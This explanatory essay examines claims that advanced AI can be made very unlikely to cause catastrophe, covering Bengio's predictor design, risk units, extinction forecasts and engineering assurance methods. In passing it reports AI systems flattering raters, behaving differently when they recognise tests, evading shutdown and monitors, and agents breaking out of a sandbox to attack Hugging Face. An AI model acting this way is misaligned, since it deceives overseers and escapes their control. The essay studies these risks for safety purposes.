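# Can powerful AI be built so that catastrophe is very unlikely? The arguments and their critics

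## What the claim of very low risk says

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people while keeping the chance of catastrophe very small. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control over AI, or mass death. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, warned of such outcomes for years. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to solve the problem. In May 2026 he told the interview podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he had found conditions under which an AI system has a "vanishingly small probability" of doing something bad of its own accord. His design is a predictor with no stake in the outcomes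 it predicts. Critics think his confidence is unjustified. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* calls the plan "not doable", and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the question of whether a related guarantee assumes what it is meant to prove.

Bengio has also continued to warn about AI. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), an interview from November, he asked companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. This is consistent with what he said in May, when he was describing a design that nobody has yet built at full scale. His November warning was about the systems that companies are building now and what people might do with them.

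### Trained systems and their goals

A neural network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from a target, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Nobody writes out line by line what the function should do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states the consequence: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) report in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* that Bengio compares this to raising a tiger cub. The keeper chooses the cub's experiences but still does not know what kind of adult it will become.

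Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes two stages in the training of the leading models. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the network takes various actions, a scoring rule rates the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach the use of software tools, and to reward conduct that human raters approve of. After training, the system goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio notes that when researchers write that such a system "seeks" or "tries" to do something, they are using shorthand for this mechanism and making no claim about consciousness.

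*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans to achieve goals, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. It also distinguishes an AI model, the trained engine, from an AI system, which is one or more models plus other parts such as a content filter. A safety argument may therefore cover a model without covering the system that contains it.

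Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A mild case is flattery. Raters tend to score text that tells them what they want to hear above text that is true, so training on their scores makes the system flatter people. Misuse means that a person directs the system to do harm, and the system may work exactly as its makers intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists a third common category, structural risks, which arise from the way many people and institutions use a technology, with no single culprit.

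The most serious fears concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful for almost any goal, and a more capable system is better at finding such intermediate steps. In such a system, the misalignment that produces flattery today could produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

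A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with, and a posterior is what those probabilities should become once the reasoner has taken the data into account. Suppose someone starts with a 1% chance that a coin has two heads and a 99% chance that it is fair. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. After ten heads, the posterior chance that the coin has two heads is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 91%. Someone who started at one in a million would reach only about 0.1% after the same ten tosses, though both reasoned correctly. A very small probability of harm calculated this way also depends on the prior and the data, so it can be the correct posterior and still be badly wrong about the world.

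### Four claims that people run together

"We can build safe AI" can mean at least four things:

1. The possibility claim: among all the AI systems that people could build, some are powerful and also very unlikely to cause catastrophe.
2. The design claim: somebody knows how to specify one of them.
3. The system claim: a particular system, the one running in the data centre, follows that design.
4. The world claim: humanity as a whole, with all its AI systems and all their users, will avoid catastrophe.

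Evidence for the possibility claim does not by itself support the design claim. In chess, for example, mathematicians proved long ago that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, yet nobody can write down the perfect strategy. When Bengio told Goldman that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, he was making the possibility claim. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go a good way towards establishing the design claim by setting out requirements and proving a theorem from them. But for the stage of the design that sorts raw text into established facts and mere reports of what someone said, they give only a list of requirements and no finished algorithm.

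The system claim needs evidence about an actual machine. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first versions will be scrappy and that the mathematics probably won't apply to them, because they will not meet all its conditions. The guarantee also requires training from scratch, so it is lost if the new training method is applied to an existing model. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Even with a working product, it would be harder still to verify that training never selected a predictor for the later effects of its predictions, as the design requires. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is difficult to test or certify by observing the system's behavior, so an inspector would have to examine how the developers built it.

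The world claim can fail even if the other three hold. If one system follows a sound design, other developers may still build something else, or a user may strip out the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover misuse, agents that developers might build on top of the predictor, or deployments in which several predictors interact. Bengio has said he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely disaster than loss of control, because he sees a technical way to avoid the latter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

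A forecast that humanity will avoid catastrophe from superintelligence can be true even if nobody knows a safe design, because people might never build superintelligence. Similarly, the verdict "not doable", if correct, defeats one candidate for the design claim but doesn't refute the possibility claim. To refute that, a critic needs an argument that covers every system people could build, which is much harder.

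### Units of risk

All four claims involve a very low probability, which means little without a unit. The probability may be per action, per year, per trained system, or over all time, and the same figure can be excellent in one unit and terrible in another.

A tiny chance of catastrophe on each action can add up to a large chance over a year. If each action independently has probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly 1 − e^(−np). A widely used system might take a billion actions in a year. If p is one in a billion, then np = 1, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−1), about 63%. To bring the yearly chance down to one in a million, the developers would need to reduce p to about one in 10¹⁵.

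That calculation depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that training has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a system that causes catastrophe at its first opportunity, and otherwise produces a harmless one. The total risk is then one in a thousand even if the system takes a billion actions, because chance enters only once, during training. Running a million copies of the same network doesn't change the total either, since any fault is common to all of them. But a thousand separately trained systems, with independent faults, bring the total back up to 63%. Converting a risk from one unit to another therefore requires knowing which events carry independent risks.

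The theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability, per trained system, that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, when deployed behind a guardrail that blocks outputs whose estimated harm is too high, it would still cause a given harmful event with a probability above a set threshold. The total chance of harm therefore depends on both the probability of a dangerous predictor and the threshold. If the first were one in a billion and the second one in a thousand (illustrative figures), the total chance of harm could still be close to one in a thousand, because a predictor just under the threshold does not count as dangerous.

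The hazard rate is the usual measure of risks that accumulate over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet, where a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. Over ten years, the same monthly hazard gives about 70%.

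That monthly figure is close to a real proposal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested as an example that regulators cap existential risk at 1% per frontier company per month. Five companies, each running at the cap with independent risks, would together produce about a 45% chance of catastrophe in a year. Bengio's standard is far stricter, although it also uses the figure 1%. He told 80,000 Hours that he could not accept "even a 1% chance that we all die", and he named no period.

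A probability of catastrophe can also be converted into a hazard rate. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75% over 18 months of rapid development. This is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.39, or an average of 0.077 a month. A reader who saw the 75% and the 0.077 in separate articles might well mistake them for conflicting estimates.

Some of the danger depends on how far developers advance AI rather than on how much time passes, so "per year" is the wrong unit for it. Gan separates state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given capability in the world and grows with each month of use, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model and grows with each gain in capability. Slowing development spreads the same gains over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use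 the extra time to make the systems safer.

A claim of very low risk is most demanding when it covers all time. Any constant annual risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts long enough. A risk of one in ten thousand a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over ten thousand years. The total can stay low forever only if the annual risk keeps falling quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of catastrophe stays just under 2%.

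### Impossible, proved, improbable, or merely not found

People also express very low risk in words, which differ in strength. "Impossible" means that no course of events leads to the failure. Bengio does not claim this for his own design. He told 80,000 Hours that the level of protection it offers is "not 100%".

"Proved under assumptions" is weaker, though it can look just as strong. A proof can show that a program, as written, never outputs a number above 100, but it does not cover a stray particle that flips a bit in the computer's memory, because it assumes that the hardware works. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the organisation's result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. One of them is that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were among randomly initialised networks. The proof is useful because it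 moves the dispute to premises like this one, which people can examine. The objection in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* applies here: the theorem adds little if the only way to confirm that a condition holds is to know already that the system is safe.

"Very improbable" is a claim about degree, so it needs a unit and a source. The number may come from counted failures, someone's judgement, or a proof. Bengio's "vanishingly small" comes from a proof, so it holds only if the proof's assumptions do.

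"No known way to fail" is the weakest of the four, because its value depends on who searched for failures, how hard they looked, and whether the system behaved normally during the search. Bengio points out that the most advanced systems can now recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a test that finds no failures may not show how they behave otherwise. He also grants that nobody, himself included, has any guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail, but he says that this is "not the bar that is sufficient for me".

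## Forecasts of catastrophe and engineering assurance

A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% is making a forecast, which is a person's stated probability that an event will happen. The forecast depends on the researcher's beliefs about how fast the technology will advance, what companies and governments will do, and how well safety research will go. An engineer who puts the chance of a meltdown at a particular reactor at one in a hundred thousand per year works from a list of the reactor's parts, records of how often such parts break, and an analysis of which combinations of failures would melt the fuel. This estimate contributes to assurance, which is justified confidence, based on a system's design, analysis and tests, that the system meets a safety requirement. Critics can check the engineer's analysis for mistakes about a particular pump or valve, but they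 can often do little more to challenge a forecast than offer another one.

Bengio offers his "vanishingly small" probability of catastrophe as assurance about one design. A 10% forecast covers everything that companies will build, including systems that don't use his design, so both estimates could be right.

### What the current forecasts count

Extinction forecasts became front-page news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted Hubinger's post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that present chatbots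 pose little risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was asked about Hubinger's figure on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September (the date is from Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it. A month later he gave the Guardian his own range for the risk of extinction over the next few decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*.

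The broadest survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The key question is how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording of the 2023 round that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes. This includes outcomes in which people survive but have no power over their future, so the median answer of 10% isn't a forecast of extinction alone. The mean was about 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

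The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a low estimate from a standing panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that a catastrophe directly caused by AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked this for two scenarios, one of slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

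At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim in the title of their book that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. This claim is conditional, so someone who agreed with it but saw only a 30% chance of anyone building such AI would put the chance of extinction at about 30%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's prospects to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

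| Forecaster | Date | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | October 2026 | Human extinction | Next few decades | 10–20% |
| AI Impacts survey, median | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None stated | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
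| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Human extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None stated | Near certainty |

### Why the figures spread so widely

Forecasts differ partly because the questions cover different periods. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance within ten years amounts to about 1.05% a year, while 10% within thirty years amounts to about 0.35%. The yearly risks implied by Hinton's two similar-sounding statements could therefore differ by a factor of three. Assumptions about technological progress matter even more. The median estimate for 2100 from the institute's expert panel is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow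 progress.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience of an event at Harvard an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years between the surveys. Irving's coin-toss estimate has a similar problem. It comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, which found its subjects through its own contacts and says they are not representative.

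Small changes in wording can greatly change forecasts about AI. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers implied an even chance by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, but the answers are 56 years apart. This sensitivity to wording is a reason not to read much into the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction in forecasts from the same kind of respondents.

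Forecasters still disagree widely. Hubinger gives extinction within ten years a higher probability than the median panel expert gives, even assuming rapid progress, to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. Other forecasts are lower still. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study involving superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, that put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The article also quotes a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the forecasts are poor evidence about the world.

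### Targets and fault trees

Reactor engineers have numerical targets for accident risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in ten thousand per reactor-year for core damage, meaning severe overheating of the fuel, and one in a hundred thousand per reactor-year for a large early release of radioactive material. A hundred reactors that exactly met the core damage benchmark for forty years would still have about a 33% chance of at least one such accident among them.

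For airliners, US and European regulators ask that any failure condition that would bring down the aircraft have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred such failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them. They also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

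Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a design meets such a target. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), this family of methods came to prominence in the Apollo space programme. One of its main tools is the fault tree. An engineer writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through everything that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

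Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Two backup diesel generators can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, batteries keep the fuel cool for some hours, and there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before they run down. The rate of core damage is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years.

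That calculation is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose instead that one generator failure in twenty comes from something that stops both, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. The chance that both generators fail is now 0.001 from the shared cause plus 0.019 × 0.019 from separate causes, or about 0.00136, compared with 0.0004 in the first calculation. Core damage after a power loss becomes 3.4 times as likely, at 0.0000068 a year. If a burst pipe and a failed emergency pump add another 0.0000005 a year, the total is 0.0000073, or about one in 137,000, which is comfortably below the American benchmark.

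The tree also helps the engineer decide what to fix. A third generator of the same make would cut the risk from power loss by only about a quarter, because the flood would stop all three. A generator of a different design, on higher ground and with its own fuel, could cut that risk by a factor of 50. A real study covers many such combinations. Plant staff supply some of the failure rates by starting the generators regularly and recording the results.

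Numbers like these mostly don't cover mistakes in software. Aviation regulators don't require a failure rate for errors in a flight-control program, because nobody has a trusted way to measure one that small. They require evidence of how the developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the code, and they require more of it where an error could bring down the aircraft. AI systems are software too, so the one-in-a-billion figure for airliners is a weaker precedent for setting them a numerical failure rate than it seems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the related point that aircraft in general are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. A test such as flying a bird into a propeller is only one step in the much longer argument that an aircraft is safe.

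### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, employers must do more than meet a target. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires them to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, a standard regulators usually call "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

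Suppose a guard rail costs £50,000, lasts 25 years, and cuts a worker's yearly chance of death from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000. Over its life it prevents 0.01 deaths on average. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000, and the rail would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule the employer would probably have to fit it anyway. The law sets no exact multiple for gross disproportion, but a cost of two and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count.

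The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, normally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. It regards a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Most of the argument over what is practicable concerns risks between those levels.

### Whether anyone can test an extinction forecast

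Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to putting any percentage on the risk of extinction. She says people who make such claims lack even concrete examples of how a superintelligent AI would lead to doom, and that the claims are unscientific because nobody can verify or refute them. UDN's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？* relays her remarks from the Guardian.

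A small calculation shows how far she is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives those ten years, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.9, or only about 1.11. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be able to compare the forecasts. Survival would be much stronger evidence against a 99% forecast, favouring the 0.1% forecast over it by a factor of about 100. But ten years of survival without superhuman AI would not count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are nearly certain of extinction only if somebody builds it.

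AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) republishes, with a new preface, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic has three options. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but they find none similar enough to extinction by AI. In their view, the disappearance of animal species and the industrial revolution are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes because the system is purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable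 people can reject". They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

The obvious reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that does nothing about AI is also acting on a view of the risk, even if that view is unstated. Often the decision requires only a rough idea of the probability. A precaution that costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L pays for itself when the probability p of that loss is greater than C/(f × L). For example, a precaution might cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. If each life is valued at $1 million, the precaution pays for itself when p is above 0.125%. Forecasters who put the probability at 1% and at 10% would both favour it, but the institute's median expert, who puts it at 0.08% by 2030 under slow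 progress, would not.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* identifies a weakness in this reply. Once extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any cost on the other side seems tolerable, although an outcome's severity tells us little about its probability. As L grows in the formula, the required p shrinks towards zero, so a wild guess can justify almost any cost. The fraction f is usually a guess too. The reply shows that decision-makers need some estimate, but it doesn't improve the available estimates.

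Hinton seems to claim less for his number than his critics suppose. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it came from neither science nor research. According to DoNews, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. Nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. It is fair to use a number as a warning in this way, but such a number is a poor basis for comparing AI designs.

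Forecasters can earn some credibility by predicting smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel makes similar forecasts, and its median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A good record on such events would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the forecasters are right about superintelligence, which could in principle go from causing no deaths to causing billions without intermediate accidents.

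### Carrying assurance over to AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to treat AI developers much as they treat the operators of nuclear reactors. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and a developer could not run its system without a credible analysis showing that the risk stays below that limit.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of a very powerful AI. The name honours Arthur Compton, who weighed the chance that the first atomic test would set the atmosphere alight. In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, scored both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, and worked out how well a chain of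 overseers would do if each one supervised a somewhat stronger system. With a gap of about 400 Elo points between the weakest overseer and the final system, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%. That figure is a forecast because, although the success rates come from measurements and a model, getting from games to the loss of control over real machines takes judgement.

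Wisakanto and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to adapt reactor engineers' methods to AI. Under their approach, assessors start with a list of aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge of particular fields and available tools, and ask what hazards each could create. They then trace how a hazard could spread through society, estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They place each estimate in a broad band, typically a factor of ten wide, because they don't think the evidence supports more precision. The assessors then add up the results in a report card.

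This is an improvement on an unexplained percentage, since other people can inspect the reasoning and dispute a particular step. But where an assessor fills in a band by judgement, the result is still a forecast. The paper acknowledges that AI assessors lack inputs that reactor engineers have. A power grid can be broken down into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network. AI systems have no long history of comparable failures. Their behaviour also changes as developers retrain them and users put them to new purposes, and they may fail in ways nobody had thought of.

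A fault tree for an AI agent illustrates the problem. Suppose the agent attempts something seriously harmful in 1% of deployments, a monitor misses 1% of attempts, and staff fail to shut the agent down in 1% of the cases the monitor misses. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in a million. But no operating records exist to supply these figures, and the failures may well have a common cause. If the developer built the monitor from the same model as the agent, whatever leads the agent to attempt harm may also lead the monitor to miss it. If the monitor misses half of the attempts and a capable agent evades shutdown half the time, the same tree gives a probability of one in 400, which is 2,500 times higher.

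Copies of one model can also fail together. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. An analyst who assumed that the agents would misbehave independently would have put the chance of so many joining at practically zero.

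Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, think that engineers should look beyond broken parts. Older methods of hazard analysis work well when an accident comes from a malfunctioning component and the system doesn't learn or change its aims. With AI, the whole system may cause harm even if every component behaves as its makers intended. The method they favour starts with the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each process and asks how that control could fail. This can uncover dangers that a fault tree misses, but it lists causes without giving a failure rate. Barrett and colleagues also say it is an open question whether the method would work for superintelligence.

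If Russell's regulator set a numerical safety limit now, no developer could show that a frontier system met it. Russell would see that as a reason to stop building such systems, while someone who thinks the danger is remote would see it as a reason not to regulate by numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues say the most dependable numerical assurances will have to come from proof.

### How low is low enough

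It is easy to see why Bengio refuses to accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies. With about eight billion people alive, that risk equals 80 million deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later, and almost nobody would approve an industrial project with that expected death toll.

It is much harder to say what risk would be acceptable. One could start from the risk to each person. An event that kills everyone gives each of us a risk of death equal to the event's probability, so the British limit for members of the public would allow an extinction risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year. Hubinger's forecast, spread evenly over the decade, is at least 100 times that. A forecast is not a safety analysis, but it is hard to imagine a regulator licensing a reactor whose own safety staff put the risk of catastrophe that high.

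Even one in 10,000 a year is far too high, because regulators demand lower probabilities for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 people or more, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a limit of one in 100,000 per year and an objective of one in ten million. If the limit fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, it would be about one in eight trillion per year for eight billion deaths. No safety argument can support so small a number, since the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger. A sensible threshold for extinction must lie between one in 10,000 and one in eight trillion per year, but the safety rules for reactors and factories don't determine where.

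The British rule about practicable precautions does not settle the matter either. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, worth £16 billion at £2 million each, before any allowance for gross disproportion. If the chance is large enough to allow such a reduction, companies and governments should be doing vastly more than they are. But someone has to establish that the measure would reduce the risk by that amount, which requires the missing failure rates.

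How much risk is acceptable also depends on the benefits. People accept some risk from nuclear reactors because they want electricity, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a few years will think each year of delay means more deaths. Such benefits could justify a higher risk threshold than the one for an industrial plant, but they are a poor argument for accepting a high risk of extinction if a slower and safer route leads to the same cures.

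Véliz points out that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, and compares the situation to banking before the 2008 financial crisis. A passenger who thinks a risk of one in a billion per flight hour is too high can take the train, but nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. A company's willingness to accept a 1% or 10% chance of extinction therefore doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable to everyone else.

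## What testing can show about rare failures

Running a system many times and counting its failures is a good way to estimate how often common failures occur. But nobody can run a test for long enough to confirm the failure rates that aviation regulators set for aircraft, let alone the much lower rates that would be needed if a failure could cause human extinction.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−np) for small p. That chance falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If p were greater than 3/n, there would therefore be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The bound is 1% after 300 such trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

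Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running at once would need 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Requiring 99% confidence would have a similar effect, so the test is long mainly because the target rate is so low.

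Popular language models answer billions of queries a day, so they would collect three billion trials within days of release. But the public would already be using the system, so the test would come too late to prevent a catastrophe during those trials.

### Ultra-reliable software

Two papers from 1993 examined the problem for computers that control aircraft and reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear if testers ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

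Running tests faster than real life helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time shrinks to about 1.3 years. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so the tester gains little or nothing.

Developers also fix the faults they find, so one could try to predict a program's future reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs ran from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

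The time between failures grows during testing because the faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Its total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while its mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

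The 3/n bound leaves out whatever the tester knew beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini included it by calculating a posterior. If a tester starts out treating every failure rate λ as equally likely, then after t failure-free hours the posterior density of λ is t·e^(−λt). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λs) over this density gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the system will run for another s hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the tester can therefore give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 and a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000, and can be 95% confident only about the next 53.

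Littlewood and Strigini admit that hardly any real tester is that ignorant, so they also considered one with definite beliefs. This tester wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the tester must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test began, so the test raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

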